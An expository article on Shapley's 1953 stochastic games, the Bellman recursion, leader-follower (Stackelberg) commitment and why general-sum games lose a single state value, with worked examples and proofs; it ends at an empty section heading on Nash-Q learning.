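# Shapley's stochastic games and the search for a Bellman recursion when one player leads and the other follows

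## What a game, a policy and a recursion are

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of players who act repeatedly in a situation that their actions help to change. At each stage, the game is in one of several states and the players choose actions. The state and the actions together determine each player's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. Each stage of delay usually multiplies a payoff's weight by a number below 1, called the discount factor. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 and solved it for two players with exactly opposed interests. He used a recursion, an equation that gives the value of a state from the values of the states that may come next.

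A policy is a player's full plan for such a game. It gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation the player may meet. In some applications one player, the leader, has to commit to a policy first. The other, the follower, sees that policy and then chooses the response that gives the follower the highest payoff. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, mention airport security, air marshals on flights and Coast Guard patrols, where an attacker can study the guards' routine before striking.

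Mathematicians can solve a problem with a single decision-maker state by state. Whether they can solve a game with a leader and a follower the same way is a longstanding open question, according to Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), who propose their own recursion in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*.

### Games with a single move

The simplest game, a matrix game, lasts one stage. Each player picks an action without seeing the other's pick, and a table lists the payoffs, with a row for each action of one player and a column for each action of the other. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) opens with a bet between Hider and Chooser. Hider hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right. Chooser picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it.

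| Chooser's winnings | Hider: one coin, left | Hider: two coins, right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks left | 1 | 0 |
| Chooser picks right | 0 | 2 |

The game is zero-sum because Hider loses whatever Chooser wins. Suppose first that each player must choose a single action and prepares for the worst. Chooser cannot guarantee winning anything, because the coins may be in the other hand. Hider can limit the loss to 1 by using the left hand. The table alone does not determine where between 0 and 1 play will end up.

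Randomising closes it. A mixed action is a probability distribution over actions. If Chooser picks left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3, the average win is 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 against one coin on the left and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 against two coins on the right. Hider has no way to push it lower. But Hider can also mix, left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3, and then Chooser averages 2/3 with either hand and has no way to push it higher. So 2/3 is the most that Chooser can guarantee and also the least to which Hider can hold Chooser. This number is the minimax value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one. If u(x, y) is the first player's average payoff when the players mix according to x and y, then

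max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

On the left side of the equation, the first player fixes a mix and the second replies to it; on the right, the order is reversed. Since the sides are equal, a player in a zero-sum game neither gains nor loses by revealing a well-chosen mix in advance. Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the best mixes for a leader to commit to in a two-player zero-sum game are exactly those that maximise the leader's guaranteed payoff. Who leads and who follows matters only when the players' interests are not strictly opposed.

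The standard solution for such general-sum games, where the payoffs need not sum to zero, comes from *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of mixed actions, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. Nash's short existence proof maps each combination to the set of combinations that are best responses to it. These sets are convex and vary with the combination in a suitably continuous way, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set of best responses and is therefore an equilibrium.

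Nash also noted that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same payoffs, but that this need not hold in general. For example, two friends each choose between two cafés without talking. Both get 2 if they meet at the good one, 1 if they meet at the bad one and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at either café is an equilibrium, but the payoffs differ, so the game has no single value.

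### One player and many stages

Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* defines a Markov decision process as a stochastic game with a single player. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions in each state, and, for each pair of state and action, a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, regardless of how the player reached that state.

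The lecture slides Stanford CS221's *Markov Decision Processes 1* contain an example small enough to solve by hand. In each round the player may quit, which pays $10 and ends the game, or stay, which pays $4. After a stay, the roll of a die ends the game with probability 1/3; otherwise there is another round. Write V for the value of still being in the game. Quitting brings 10. Staying brings 4 at once and a 2/3 chance of being in the same position again, which is worth V. Hence

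V = max { 10, 4 + (2/3) V }.

The best policy is to stay in every round. If staying is the better choice, then V = 4 + (2/3) V, so V = 12, which is more than the 10 from quitting. Quitting at once can't be best, because staying for one round and quitting in the next would bring 4 + 20/3, or about 10.67.

The same reasoning works for any number of states. With r for the reward, p for the probabilities and γ for the discount factor, the value of state s satisfies

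V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The die game has no discount factor, but its 2/3 chance of going on does the same job: a discount factor acts like a chance that the game stops.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves it by putting a guess into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess and repeating. In the die game, a first guess of 10 leads to 10.67, then 11.11, then 11.41, and the distance from 12 shrinks by a third each time. Neyman proves that this always works when the discount factor γ is below 1. Raising the guess by c in every state raises the right-hand side by exactly γc, and raising it in only some states never lowers the right-hand side. Two guesses that differ by at most d in any state therefore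 produce results that differ by at most γd. A map with this property is a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting point.

Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state. Neyman credits David Blackwell with the theorem that no policy, even one that randomises or depends on everything that happened earlier, does better from any starting state. The lecturers of Stanford CS221 give the intuition that whenever the player returns to a state, the problem ahead is exactly the same as before, so the same action is best again.

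Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, started with the classical approach, which uses no recursion and instead lists every possible sequence of decisions and picks the best. Two choices at each of twenty stages already make more than a million sequences. Bellman instead asked only what to do now, given the current state. This relies on his principle of optimality: whatever the first decisions were, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from the state those decisions led to.

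Suppose a plan can reach a state from which the rest of the plan is not optimal. Switching to a better continuation there would not change the earlier rewards or the probability of reaching that state, so it would improve the whole plan. The original plan was therefore not optimal, which proves the principle. This proof works only if changing the later part of a plan does not affect what happens earlier.

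A recursion also depends on choosing the right state. One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines and one delicate machine. Each use of the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in the chosen mine or, with some probability, breaks it permanently. The order in which the owner has worked the mines doesn't matter, so the state is the pair of amounts left in the ground, and the recursion runs over these pairs. When a problem seems to depend on its history, it can often be solved by finding a richer state that includes whatever part of the history still matters.

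Bellman also applied the method to two players with opposed interests. In a "game of survival" the players repeat one zero-sum matrix game, each with a stock of money, until one of them is ruined. The state is the two stocks, and its value is the probability that the first player ruins the second. This value equals the minimax value of a table that lists, for each pair of actions, the value of the state they would lead to. Bellman cited Shapley's paper, then a year old, for further developments. In a footnote he added that the approach also applies to nonzero-sum games and referred the reader elsewhere for the details.

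### What commitment adds

Games with a leader and a follower are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, or leadership games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, use both terms and allow for several followers. Conitzer gives the textbook example of two firms that compete on quantity. A firm that can commit to its output before its rival decides may do much better than if both decided simultaneously.

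A small matrix shows why. The leader chooses U or D, the follower chooses L or R, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower: L | Follower: R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader: D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays U because it gives a payoff one higher than D whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays L. This makes (U, L) the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 2.

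Suppose now that the leader can commit to D. The follower sees the commitment and plays R, which gives the follower 1 instead of the 0 from L. The leader gets 3. Conitzer stresses that the follower must see the commitment and that it must be binding. Just announcing D would not help, because the leader would still get one more by playing U. The follower would expect that and play L.

A mixed commitment earns the leader even more. If the leader plays U with probability p, the follower expects p from L and 1 − p from R, and so prefers R when p is below 1/2. In that range the leader's average payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which grows with p. At p = 1/2 the follower expects 1/2 from either action. If the follower breaks the tie by playing R, the leader gets 3.5, the most any commitment can earn in this game.

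To get 3.5, the leader must commit to the probabilities and hide the draw from the follower. If the leader instead tossed a coin and committed to the result, the follower would see the outcome and answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average 2.5.

Whether the leader has a best commitment depends on how the follower breaks the tie. If the follower played L, the even mix would bring the leader only 1.5, and no commitment would be best, because the leader could get arbitrarily close to 3.5 but never reach it. The usual convention breaks the follower's ties in the leader's favour. The leader's best commitment under this convention, together with the follower's response, is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In this matrix the leader loses almost nothing without the convention, since playing U with probability 0.49 gives the follower a strict reason to choose R and still brings the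 leader 3.49.

With that convention, being able to commit to a mix never hurts the leader in a two-player game. The leader can always commit to their own part of a Nash equilibrium. The follower's part is a best response to it, so the leader gets at least the equilibrium payoff. Committing to a single action can leave the leader worse off. In the coin game, a Chooser who had to name a hand in advance would win nothing instead of 2/3.

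Dibangoye and colleagues use "asymmetric" in "asymmetric commitment" to mean this inequality of roles. In their model, neither player is better informed or more patient than the other. Both see the current state at every stage, each remembers their own past actions, and one discount factor applies to both. The follower does know the leader's policy, but that knowledge is part of what it means for the leader to commit.

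Neyman points out that a player who faces a fixed stationary policy is in a Markov decision process, since the opponent's moves become part of the probabilities that determine the next state. The follower can therefore use the Bellman equation once the leader has committed to such a policy. The leader's problem is harder, because each policy the leader considers gives the follower a different problem. In the matrix above, once the follower has settled on R, the leader would rather play U for 4 than D for 3. In a one-player problem such a switch would be an improvement, but here a follower who knows that the switch is part of the plan plays L from the start, and the leader's payoff falls back to 2.

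## Shapley's 1953 model and its recursion for zero-sum games

The leader's switch from D to U backfires because the follower had not been minimizing the leader's payoff against D. The follower could have played L and cut that payoff from 3 to 1, but had no reason to. In a zero-sum game the follower always minimizes the leader's payoff, because doing so maximizes the follower's own. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) treated the zero-sum case and showed that a recursion over states gives both the value of the game and a way to play it.

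Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit Shapley's six-page 1953 paper with the first general dynamic model of a game. Neyman and Sorin (2003) reprinted it as the opening chapter of *Stochastic Games and Applications*, fifty years after its publication.

### The model

"In a stochastic game the play proceeds by steps from position to position," Shapley begins. A position is a state, and the game has finitely many of them, numbered 1 to N. At position k the first player picks a row i and the second player picks a column j, neither seeing the other's choice beforehand. The second player then pays the first an amount a(k, i, j), which may be negative. After the payment the game stops with probability s(k, i, j). Otherwise it moves to a position l, with probability p(l | k, i, j), and the players choose again there. For every position and every pair of actions,

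s(k, i, j) + Σ p(l | k, i, j) = 1,

where the sum runs over all positions l.

The payments simply add up, with no discount factor. The total stays finite because Shapley requires every stopping probability to be positive. Write s for the smallest of them and M for the largest payment in either direction. The chance that the game is still going after t moves is at most (1 − s)^t, so the expected total cannot exceed

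M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s.

If every move has at least a 10% chance of ending the game and no payment is above $5, neither player can expect to win more than $50.

Every payment to the first player comes from the second, so the model and the theorems about it cover only zero-sum games. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits A. M. Fink with extending the existence of equilibria to general-sum games. In Shapley's model, the players move simultaneously at every position, so neither leads.

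As in the die game, the stopping probability acts as a discount factor. Suppose all stopping probabilities equal s. The players reach move t + 1 only if the game has not stopped after t moves, which happens with probability (1 − s)^t. On average, a payment at that move therefore counts for (1 − s)^t times its size, as it would in an endless game with discount factor γ = 1 − s. Gujar's *Stochastic Games* lists this among the applications of Shapley's result.

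Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, shows how to translate the general case, in which the stopping chance varies, into a discounted game. The discount factor is 1 − s(k, i, j), the chance that the game goes on, so it depends on the position and the actions. The transition probabilities become p(l | k, i, j) divided by that chance. For example, an interest rate of 25% per move means a discount factor of 1/1.25 = 0.8, or a stopping chance of 0.2. The stopping game gives full payoffs for a random length of time, while the discounted game gives ever smaller payoffs forever. But the players care only about expected totals, so every pair of policies is worth the same in both games.

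### The equation and its proof

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite tables. A German-language review of *Stochastic Games* points out that the theorem does not apply directly here, because the game has no fixed maximum length. A single table for the whole game would need infinitely many rows, one for each complete plan, so Shapley solved N small tables instead.

Suppose the players already knew v(l), the value of starting at position l, for every l. Position k would then be a one-move game, the stage game, whose entry for actions i and j is the immediate payment plus the expected value of what comes next. Write val for the minimax value of a table. The values then have to satisfy

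v(k) = val [ a(k, i, j) + Σ p(l | k, i, j) v(l) ] for k = 1, …, N.

Shapley's first theorem is that these N equations have exactly one solution, which gives the values of the game. His second is that each player has an optimal stationary policy, which uses an optimal mix for the stage game at each position. If the second player has only one action everywhere, val becomes a maximum and the equation becomes the Bellman equation for a single decision-maker. Gujar lists this case too, under the name "dynamic programming model".

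The proof starts with two ordinary tables of the same size, B and C. If their corresponding entries differ by at most d, their values also differ by at most d. Suppose the first player takes an optimal mix for C and uses it in B. This mix earns at least val C against every column of C, so it earns at least val C − d against every column of B. Hence val B ≥ val C − d, and exchanging the two tables gives val C ≥ val B − d.

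Next, take two guesses at the values, w and w′, which differ by at most d at any position. Put each of them into the right-hand side of Shapley's equation. In the stage game at k, the entry for actions i and j changes by

Σ p(l | k, i, j) [ w(l) − w′(l) ],

which is at most d times the chance that the game goes on, and so at most (1 − s)d. By the fact about tables, the value of the stage game changes by no more than that. The map from guesses to stage-game values is therefore a contraction with factor 1 − s.

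As with one player, each change from one guess to the next is at most 1 − s times the previous change, so repeating the map makes the guesses approach a limit, which solves the equation. The equation has only one solution. To see this, let D be the largest difference between two solutions at any position. The map leaves both solutions unchanged but also brings them to within (1 − s)D of each other, so D must be 0.

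We have not yet shown that v, the solution of the equation, is the value of the game. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, retraces Shapley's argument, which cuts the game off after t moves. If the first guess is 0 everywhere, the t-th guess is exactly the value of this shortened game, which one can find by working backwards from the last move. Everything after move t is worth at most (1 − s)^t M/s to either player, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

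The optimal policies come out of a similar calculation. Let the first player always use an optimal mix for the stage game built from v. Whatever the second player does at position k, the expected payment on this move plus the expected v of the next position is then at least v(k), where a game that has stopped counts as 0. The same is true at the next position and at the one after that. Over t moves this adds up to

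expected payments in the first t moves + expected v of the position reached ≥ v(k).

The second term is at most (1 − s)^t M/s, since no value exceeds M/s and the game is still going with probability at most (1 − s)^t. Payments after move t can cost the first player at most the same amount again. The first player's expected total is therefore at least

v(k) − 2(1 − s)^t M/s.

This holds for every t, so the total is at least v(k). The same argument with the players' roles reversed shows that the second player can keep the total at or below v(k), so v(k) is the value of the game.

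The guarantee holds even if the opponent's policy is non-stationary and depends on the whole history of play, because it holds separately at every move.

The argument also covers approximately optimal play. A player whose mix is within ε of optimal in each stage game loses at most ε per move. The expected number of moves is at most 1/s, so the total loss is at most ε/s. In *Discounted Stochastic Games*, Sorin proves the corresponding bound for discounted games. A player can therefore stop the recursion after finitely many rounds and still play nearly optimally.

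### A game with one position

The smallest interesting case has a single position with two actions for each player.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | pays 1; play again with probability 1/2 | pays 0; stop |
| Row 2 | pays 0; stop | pays 1; stop |

The row player wants to match the column player, and a match in the top-left cell brings a half chance of another round. The largest payment M is 1 and the smallest stopping chance s is 1/2, so the value cannot exceed 2. Shapley's equation is

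v = val [[1 + v/2, 0], [0, 1]],

where the inner brackets are the rows of the table.

To solve it, write a for the top-left entry. A row player who uses row 1 with probability x gets xa on average against column 1 and 1 − x against column 2. The two are equal when x = 1/(1 + a), and both then equal a/(1 + a), which is the value of the table. Putting in a = 1 + v/2 gives

v = (2 + v)/(4 + v), or v² + 3v − 2 = 0,

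so v = (√17 − 3)/2, about 0.5616. The quadratic has another root at about −3.56, but there a is negative and the formula for the value no longer applies. The row player uses row 1 with probability 1/(1 + 1.2808), or about 0.438, and the column player uses column 1 with the same probability.

Repetition from a first guess of 0 gets there quickly:

| Guess for v | Top-left entry | Value of the stage game |
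|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5556 |
| 0.5556 | 1.2778 | 0.5610 |
| 0.5610 | 1.2805 | 0.5615 |

The contraction factor of 1/2 guarantees that each round at least halves the error, but near the solution the error shrinks about tenfold per round. The factor 1 − s covers the worst case, in which the players always land in the top-left cell. Under optimal play they land there with probability 0.438 × 0.438, or about 0.19, and the game then continues half the time. The overall probability of continuing is therefore about 0.096, and each round near the solution multiplies the error by about this amount.

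The row player uses row 1 less than half the time, although a match there is worth more than a match in row 2. The column player also knows this, so a smaller probability of row 1 is enough to make column 1 as bad for the column player as column 2, and the row player gains by putting the rest on row 2. A row player who ignored the future would mix evenly. The column player would then always choose column 2 and hold the row player to 0.5.

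The example also has an irrational value, although its data are whole numbers and halves. Vrieze gives another such game. A linear program with rational data always has a rational optimum, so no single linear program with the game's data as coefficients can compute the value in general.

### Why committing first changes nothing

Suppose the row player must announce a policy before the game starts and chooses the stationary one with x = 0.438. The column player then faces a Markov decision process and, as Vrieze shows, need only compare policies that always pick the same column. Always choosing column 1 gives an expected loss of x/(1 − x/2), or 0.5616, since the column player loses x on average each round and the game continues with probability x/2. Always choosing column 2 gives an expected loss of 1 − x, which is also 0.5616. Knowing the row player's policy doesn't help the column player.

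The row player also cannot gain by committing, even to a more elaborate policy than a stationary one, such as a threat to change the mix in later rounds if the column player picks column 1 in the first round. The column player has a stationary policy that holds the row player to at most 0.5616 whatever the row player does. A follower who best-responds does at least as well as that.

Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, states the general result in the same form as von Neumann's theorem. If u(π, ρ) is the first player's expected total when the players use policies π and ρ, then

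max over π of min over ρ of u(π, ρ) = min over ρ of max over π of u(π, ρ).

The equation holds whether the players choose among all policies or only among stationary ones, so the leader's best commitment gives the leader the value of the simultaneous game. How the follower breaks ties doesn't matter either, because responses that are equally good for the follower give the leader the same payoff. These results assume that the leader's action does not limit which actions the follower may take. In some zero-sum games with such limits, it matters who moves first.

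The recursion needs one number to stand for everything that can happen after a position. The minimax value of a table is such a number, since any optimal mix of one player yields it against any optimal mix of the other. The players therefore do not have to agree on which optimal mixes to use, and the stage game at k depends on play at l only through v(l). In a general-sum game, the equilibria of a single table can have different payoffs, as in the example of the two cafés, so the table may not have a single equilibrium value to use in the recursion.

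Sorin derives the contraction from the same two properties as in the one-player case. One of them, monotonicity, now means that raising some entries of a table never lowers its value, which makes it safe to plan backwards against an opponent. If the leader finds a better continuation from position l, the follower may respond by steering the game away from l, but the follower could have done that before the improvement too. The leader's guarantee from the start therefore cannot fall, and the leader can improve the plan one position at a time without considering how the follower's earlier moves will change.

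### Games that never stop

Shapley's proof needs s to be positive. As s shrinks towards 0, the contraction factor approaches 1 and the bound M/s grows without limit. At s = 0 the total payment may be infinite, so the payoff has to be defined differently, usually as the long-run average per move.

The standard example of what can go wrong is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. Every day the second player chooses 0 or 1 and the first player tries to predict the choice, winning a point if correct. This continues until the first player predicts 1, which fixes that day's choices forever. The first player then wins a point every day if that prediction was correct and never wins another if it was wrong.

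With a discount factor γ, Shapley's equation solves this game. Scale the payoffs by 1 − γ, so that a point every day is worth 1. Then

v = val [[(1 − γ) + γv, γv], [0, 1]],

where the first row stands for predicting 0 and the first column for choosing 0. The solution is v = 1/2 for every γ. The first player's optimal policy is to predict 1 each day with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/11 when γ = 0.9 and 1/101 when γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, this probability goes to 0. In the limit the first player never predicts 1, and a second player who always chooses 1 then concedes nothing. The optimal policies have a limit, but the limit is a terrible policy.

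Letting the probability vary from day to day does not help, as Vrieze explains. Suppose the first player's policy depends only on the date and the current state. The first player then has some total probability of ever predicting 1, and all but a small part δ of it falls before some day T. The second player can compute T, choose 0 until then and choose 1 afterwards. If the first player predicts 1 before T, the prediction is wrong and earns nothing from then on. If the first prediction of 1 comes after T, it is correct, but this happens with probability at most δ. If the first player never predicts 1, every prediction after T is wrong. The first player's long-run average is therefore at most δ, which the second player can make as small as desired.

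Yet the undiscounted Big Match has a value of 1/2. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that the first player can get arbitrarily close to this value with a policy that depends on the history of play, although no policy attains it. So even in a zero-sum game, the current state is enough to guide good play only because of discounting.

The question of whether every undiscounted zero-sum game has a value remained open until the early 1980s. Bewley and Kohlberg (1976), in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games*, proved that two natural candidates for this value agree: the value of the game with n moves, divided by n, as n grows, and the suitably scaled value of the discounted game as the interest rate goes to 0. They also showed that, at low interest rates, the discounted value can be written as a series in a fractional power of the rate. Their main tool was a theorem of Alfred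 Tarski about statements built from polynomial equations and inequalities. It applies because Shapley's equation is such a statement.

This left open whether a player can guarantee that common limit with one policy, without knowing how long the game will last. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved that each player can guarantee it to within any chosen error ε, both in the infinite game and in every sufficiently long finite one. Their policy divides the game into blocks. Within each block, the player uses one of Shapley's stationary policies, optimal for some discounted version of the game. A running tally of past payoffs determines the discount factor for the next block, so the policy as a whole depends on the history. The player becomes more patient after doing well and less patient after doing badly.

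### Computing the value

The proof of Shapley's theorem also gives an algorithm. It starts with a guess of 0 for every state, solves the N stage games, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. After t rounds the error is at most (1 − s)^t M/s. With M = 1 and s = 1/2, eleven rounds guarantee an error below 0.001. With s = 0.01, the same guarantee takes 1,146 rounds.

Policy iteration takes more computation per round. It uses the current guess to compute one player's optimal mixes in the stage games, fixes them for the whole game, and solves the other player's Markov decision process exactly to get the next guess. If the column player's mix is fixed in the one-position example, a first guess of 0 leads to 0.6667, then 0.5714, then 0.5625. These numbers approach the value, 0.5616, from above because the column player can hold the row player to each of them. They are therefore upper bounds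 on the value, while the iterates that rise from 0 are lower bounds.

Hoffman and Karp (1966), in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, gave a convergent algorithm for games that never stop by adapting Ronald Howard's method for single decision-makers. According to Mertens and Neyman, Hoffman and Karp also proved that such a game has a value if it is irreducible, meaning play eventually gets from any state to any other, whatever the players do. The Big Match is not irreducible, because a prediction of 1 is irreversible.

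Some classes of games are much easier to solve. Vrieze describes games in which only one player's actions affect the transitions, and a single linear program solves these. If the state determines which player controls the transitions, a finite sequence of linear programs is enough.

*A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) characterises the value of the general zero-sum game separately for each starting state. It begins with the pure stationary policies, which fix one action per state without randomising. If each player picks one of these, the game reduces to a Markov chain, and its discounted payoff from the starting state is a ratio of two determinants, D/E, where E is positive. The value of a table of these ratios can differ from the value of the game. In the one-position example the table is [[2, 0], [0, 1]], since a pair that always meets in the top-left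 cell collects 2 on average. The table's value is 2/3, while the game's is 0.5616. They differ because the table describes players who draw an action once and repeat it forever, whereas the real players can randomise afresh in every round.

Attia and Oliu-Barton instead write D − zE into each cell, where z is an unknown number. The value of the stochastic game is the one z for which this table has value 0. In the example, D is the payment and E is the stopping chance, so the table is

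[[1 − z/2, −z], [−z, 1 − z]].

Its value is 0 when (1 − z/2)(1 − z) = z², which is again the equation z² + 3z − 2 = 0. This is expected with only one state, because the new table is Shapley's stage game with v subtracted from every entry. With several states, Shapley's equations link the values at all states, while the new formula gives the value at one state without the others. Raising z lowers every entry, so one can find the right z by repeatedly halving an interval. Attia and Oliu-Barton also let the discount rate go to 0 and obtained a formula for the undiscounted value, whose existence Mertens and Neyman had proved nearly forty years earlier.

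The drawback is the table's size. With ten states and two actions per state, each player has 2^10 = 1,024 pure stationary policies, so the table has over a million cells. Oliu-Barton's algorithm, which is based on the formula, runs in time polynomial in the number of these policies, which grows exponentially with the number of states. It still improved on an earlier method by Hansen and colleagues, whose running time was polynomial in the number of actions but doubly exponential in the number of states.

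In 2019, Attia and Oliu-Barton described finding the value in time polynomial in the size of the whole game as "a famous open problem in computer science". The question arises even for simple stochastic games, in which only one player's action matters at each state. For these games, deciding whether the value exceeds a given number is in both NP and co-NP, so either answer has a short proof. Mathematicians eventually found polynomial-time algorithms for several problems with this property, including primality testing and linear programming.

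Shapley's recursion fails the test only because of games that rarely stop. A stopping chance of one in a million takes only a few more digits to write down than one in a hundred, but the bound on the number of rounds is over ten thousand times larger. In lecture notes from November 2024, Farina still described the general zero-sum problem as open, and noted that it becomes tractable if the discount factor stays a fixed distance below 1 and an approximate solution is enough.

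## General-sum games from 1964: equilibria exist but the single value is lost

Fink's *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (1964) and Takahashi's *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (1964), published in the same journal volume, extended Shapley's model to any finite number of players and dropped the requirement that one player's gain be another's loss. Fink had in mind n firms competing for a market, whose decisions this period affect the game they play next period. Both papers proved that a discounted game always has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. Neither could offer a counterpart to Shapley's v(k), a single number for each state that can be computed by applying a map repeatedly.

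### What goes wrong in the stage game

In the café game from the first section, two friends get 2 or 1 each for meeting and 0 for missing each other. Suppose the game has an earlier stage, at which one of them decides for both. Staying at home gives each friend 1.2 and ends the game. Going out leads to the café game at the next stage, with a discount factor of 0.9.

To compare the two options, the friend needs the value of the café game, which is 2 if they will meet at the good café and 1 if they will meet at the bad one. In a third equilibrium, each picks the good café with probability 1/3 and gets 2/3 on average. Going out is therefore worth 1.8, 0.9 or 0.6 today, and staying at home is better in two of the three cases. The earlier state has no single value until it is settled which equilibrium the friends will play. This problem, called equilibrium selection, does not arise in zero-sum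 games.

The friends always get the same payoff, so a planner controlling both would face an ordinary Markov decision process. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that this reduction preserves the optimal value but does not specify which optimal joint action each player will aim for when there are several. With two equally good cafés, the friends could still choose different ones.

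A fixed rule for selecting equilibria, such as "take the one with the highest total payoff", does settle the value of the café game. It does not bring back the contraction, which can fail even when there is nothing to select. Here is the leader-follower matrix from the first section again, except that the players now move simultaneously and the payoffs in the top row depend on a number x:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
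|---|---|---|
| Player 1: U | x, 1 | x + 2, 0 |
| Player 1: D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If x = 0.9, Player 1 does better with D whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 answers with R, and Player 1 gets 3. If x = 1.1, Player 1 does better with U whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 answers with L, and Player 1 gets 1.1. Each version has exactly one equilibrium, yet raising two of Player 1's payoffs by 0.2 lowers Player 1's equilibrium payoff by 1.9.

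The value of a zero-sum game never falls when entries in its payoff table rise, and it never changes by more than the largest change in an entry. According to Sorin, the general proof uses a fixed point among policies instead of payoffs because general-sum games lose the first property, monotonicity.

### The proofs of 1964

Fink recovers a contraction by holding the other players' policies fixed. Let x be a combination of stationary policies, one for each player. Against the others' policies in x, each player faces a Markov decision process, so the one-player Bellman map is a contraction. Iterating it converges to the best value the player can reach from each state while the others stick to x. Fink lets the players have different discount factors, and the largest serves as the contraction factor.

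Let φ(x) be the set of combinations y in which every player's mix at every state attains that best value. If x belongs to φ(x), every player is best-responding, so x is an equilibrium.

Kakutani's theorem, which Nash had used for one-shot games, guarantees that such an x exists. It applies because a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own mix. If two mixes are both optimal against x, so is every blend of them, which makes φ(x) convex. The best values also vary continuously with x, so a limit of best responses is a best response to the limit.

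The matrix above shows why the theorem has to work with sets of best responses. At x = 1, Player 1 is indifferent between U and D, so every mix of the two is a best response. These mixes connect "always D" to "always U". A contraction can't represent this, because it is continuous and maps each point to a single point.

Takahashi kept Shapley's stopping probability instead of using a discount factor, and allowed infinitely many actions as long as the action sets are compact and the payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous. The proof uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg instead of a contraction. It defines a map that takes values v and policies x and returns the best values against x when v describes the future, together with all the policies that attain them. The theorem gives a pair (v, x) that the map can return unchanged, and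 the policies in that pair form an equilibrium.

Unlike Shapley's fixed point, this one need not be unique, and the proof gives no procedure for approaching it. If the friends play the café game forever with a discount factor of 0.9, always meeting at the good café is a stationary equilibrium worth 20 to each. Always meeting at the bad one is also an equilibrium, worth 10 to each, and so is always mixing, worth 6.67.

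The recursion does survive as a test. Suppose someone proposes a value for each player at each state. Build the stage games from these numbers and look for an equilibrium in each whose payoffs are exactly the proposed values. Sorin proves that if every stage game has one, then playing those equilibria at every visit is an equilibrium of the whole game. With E(s, v) for the set of equilibrium payoffs of the stage game at s, the condition is

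v(s) ∈ E(s, v) for every state s.

Shapley's equation has the same form, with "=" in place of "∈". In the café game, 20, 10 and 6.67 all satisfy the condition with "∈". If the continuation value is 10, each friend gets 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 when both go to the bad café and only 0.9 × 10 = 9 when they miss each other, so neither gains by going to the good café alone.

### Working backwards from a last stage

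If the game has a fixed last stage, selecting equilibria causes no trouble. The procedure Farina describes sets all values after the last stage to 0. At the last stage, it computes some Nash equilibrium of the stage game at each state and records the payoffs as that state's values. It then uses these values to build the stage games one stage earlier, and repeats the process back to the first stage.

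Any equilibrium can be selected at each stage, because the recursion works backward from the last stage. When it reaches stage t, the values of the possible next states are already fixed. A player's action at stage t can change which state comes next but not the value of that state, so no player gains by deviating from the selected equilibrium at stage t alone. Deviating at several stages doesn't help either. Undoing the last deviation never hurts the deviator, and the same is then true of the one before it, and so on back to the first. In the example with the stay-at-home option, the friends go out if the good café is selected and stay in if the bad one is. Both are equilibria of the two-stage game.

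The result is one equilibrium among many, and in others play depends on more than the current state. Suppose that, before the café game, the first friend can do the second a favour that lowers the first friend's own payoff by 0.5. They could settle on the good café if the favour is done and on the bad one if it isn't. Refusing saves 0.5 but loses 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 0.9, so the first friend does the favour. The café game is the same state either way, but it is worth 2 after the favour and 1 after a refusal. When the choice of equilibrium can depend on the past, the current state no longer determines the value of what follows.

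An infinite game has no last stage to work backward from. Shapley could start from an arbitrary guess of the values because his operator is a contraction, so the effect of the guess dies out as stages are added. In a general-sum game that effect can last. A small change in the next stage's values can switch the current stage to a different equilibrium, which changes the values one stage further back by a large amount. The first-stage policy may therefore keep changing however many stages one adds.

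### Nash-Q learning

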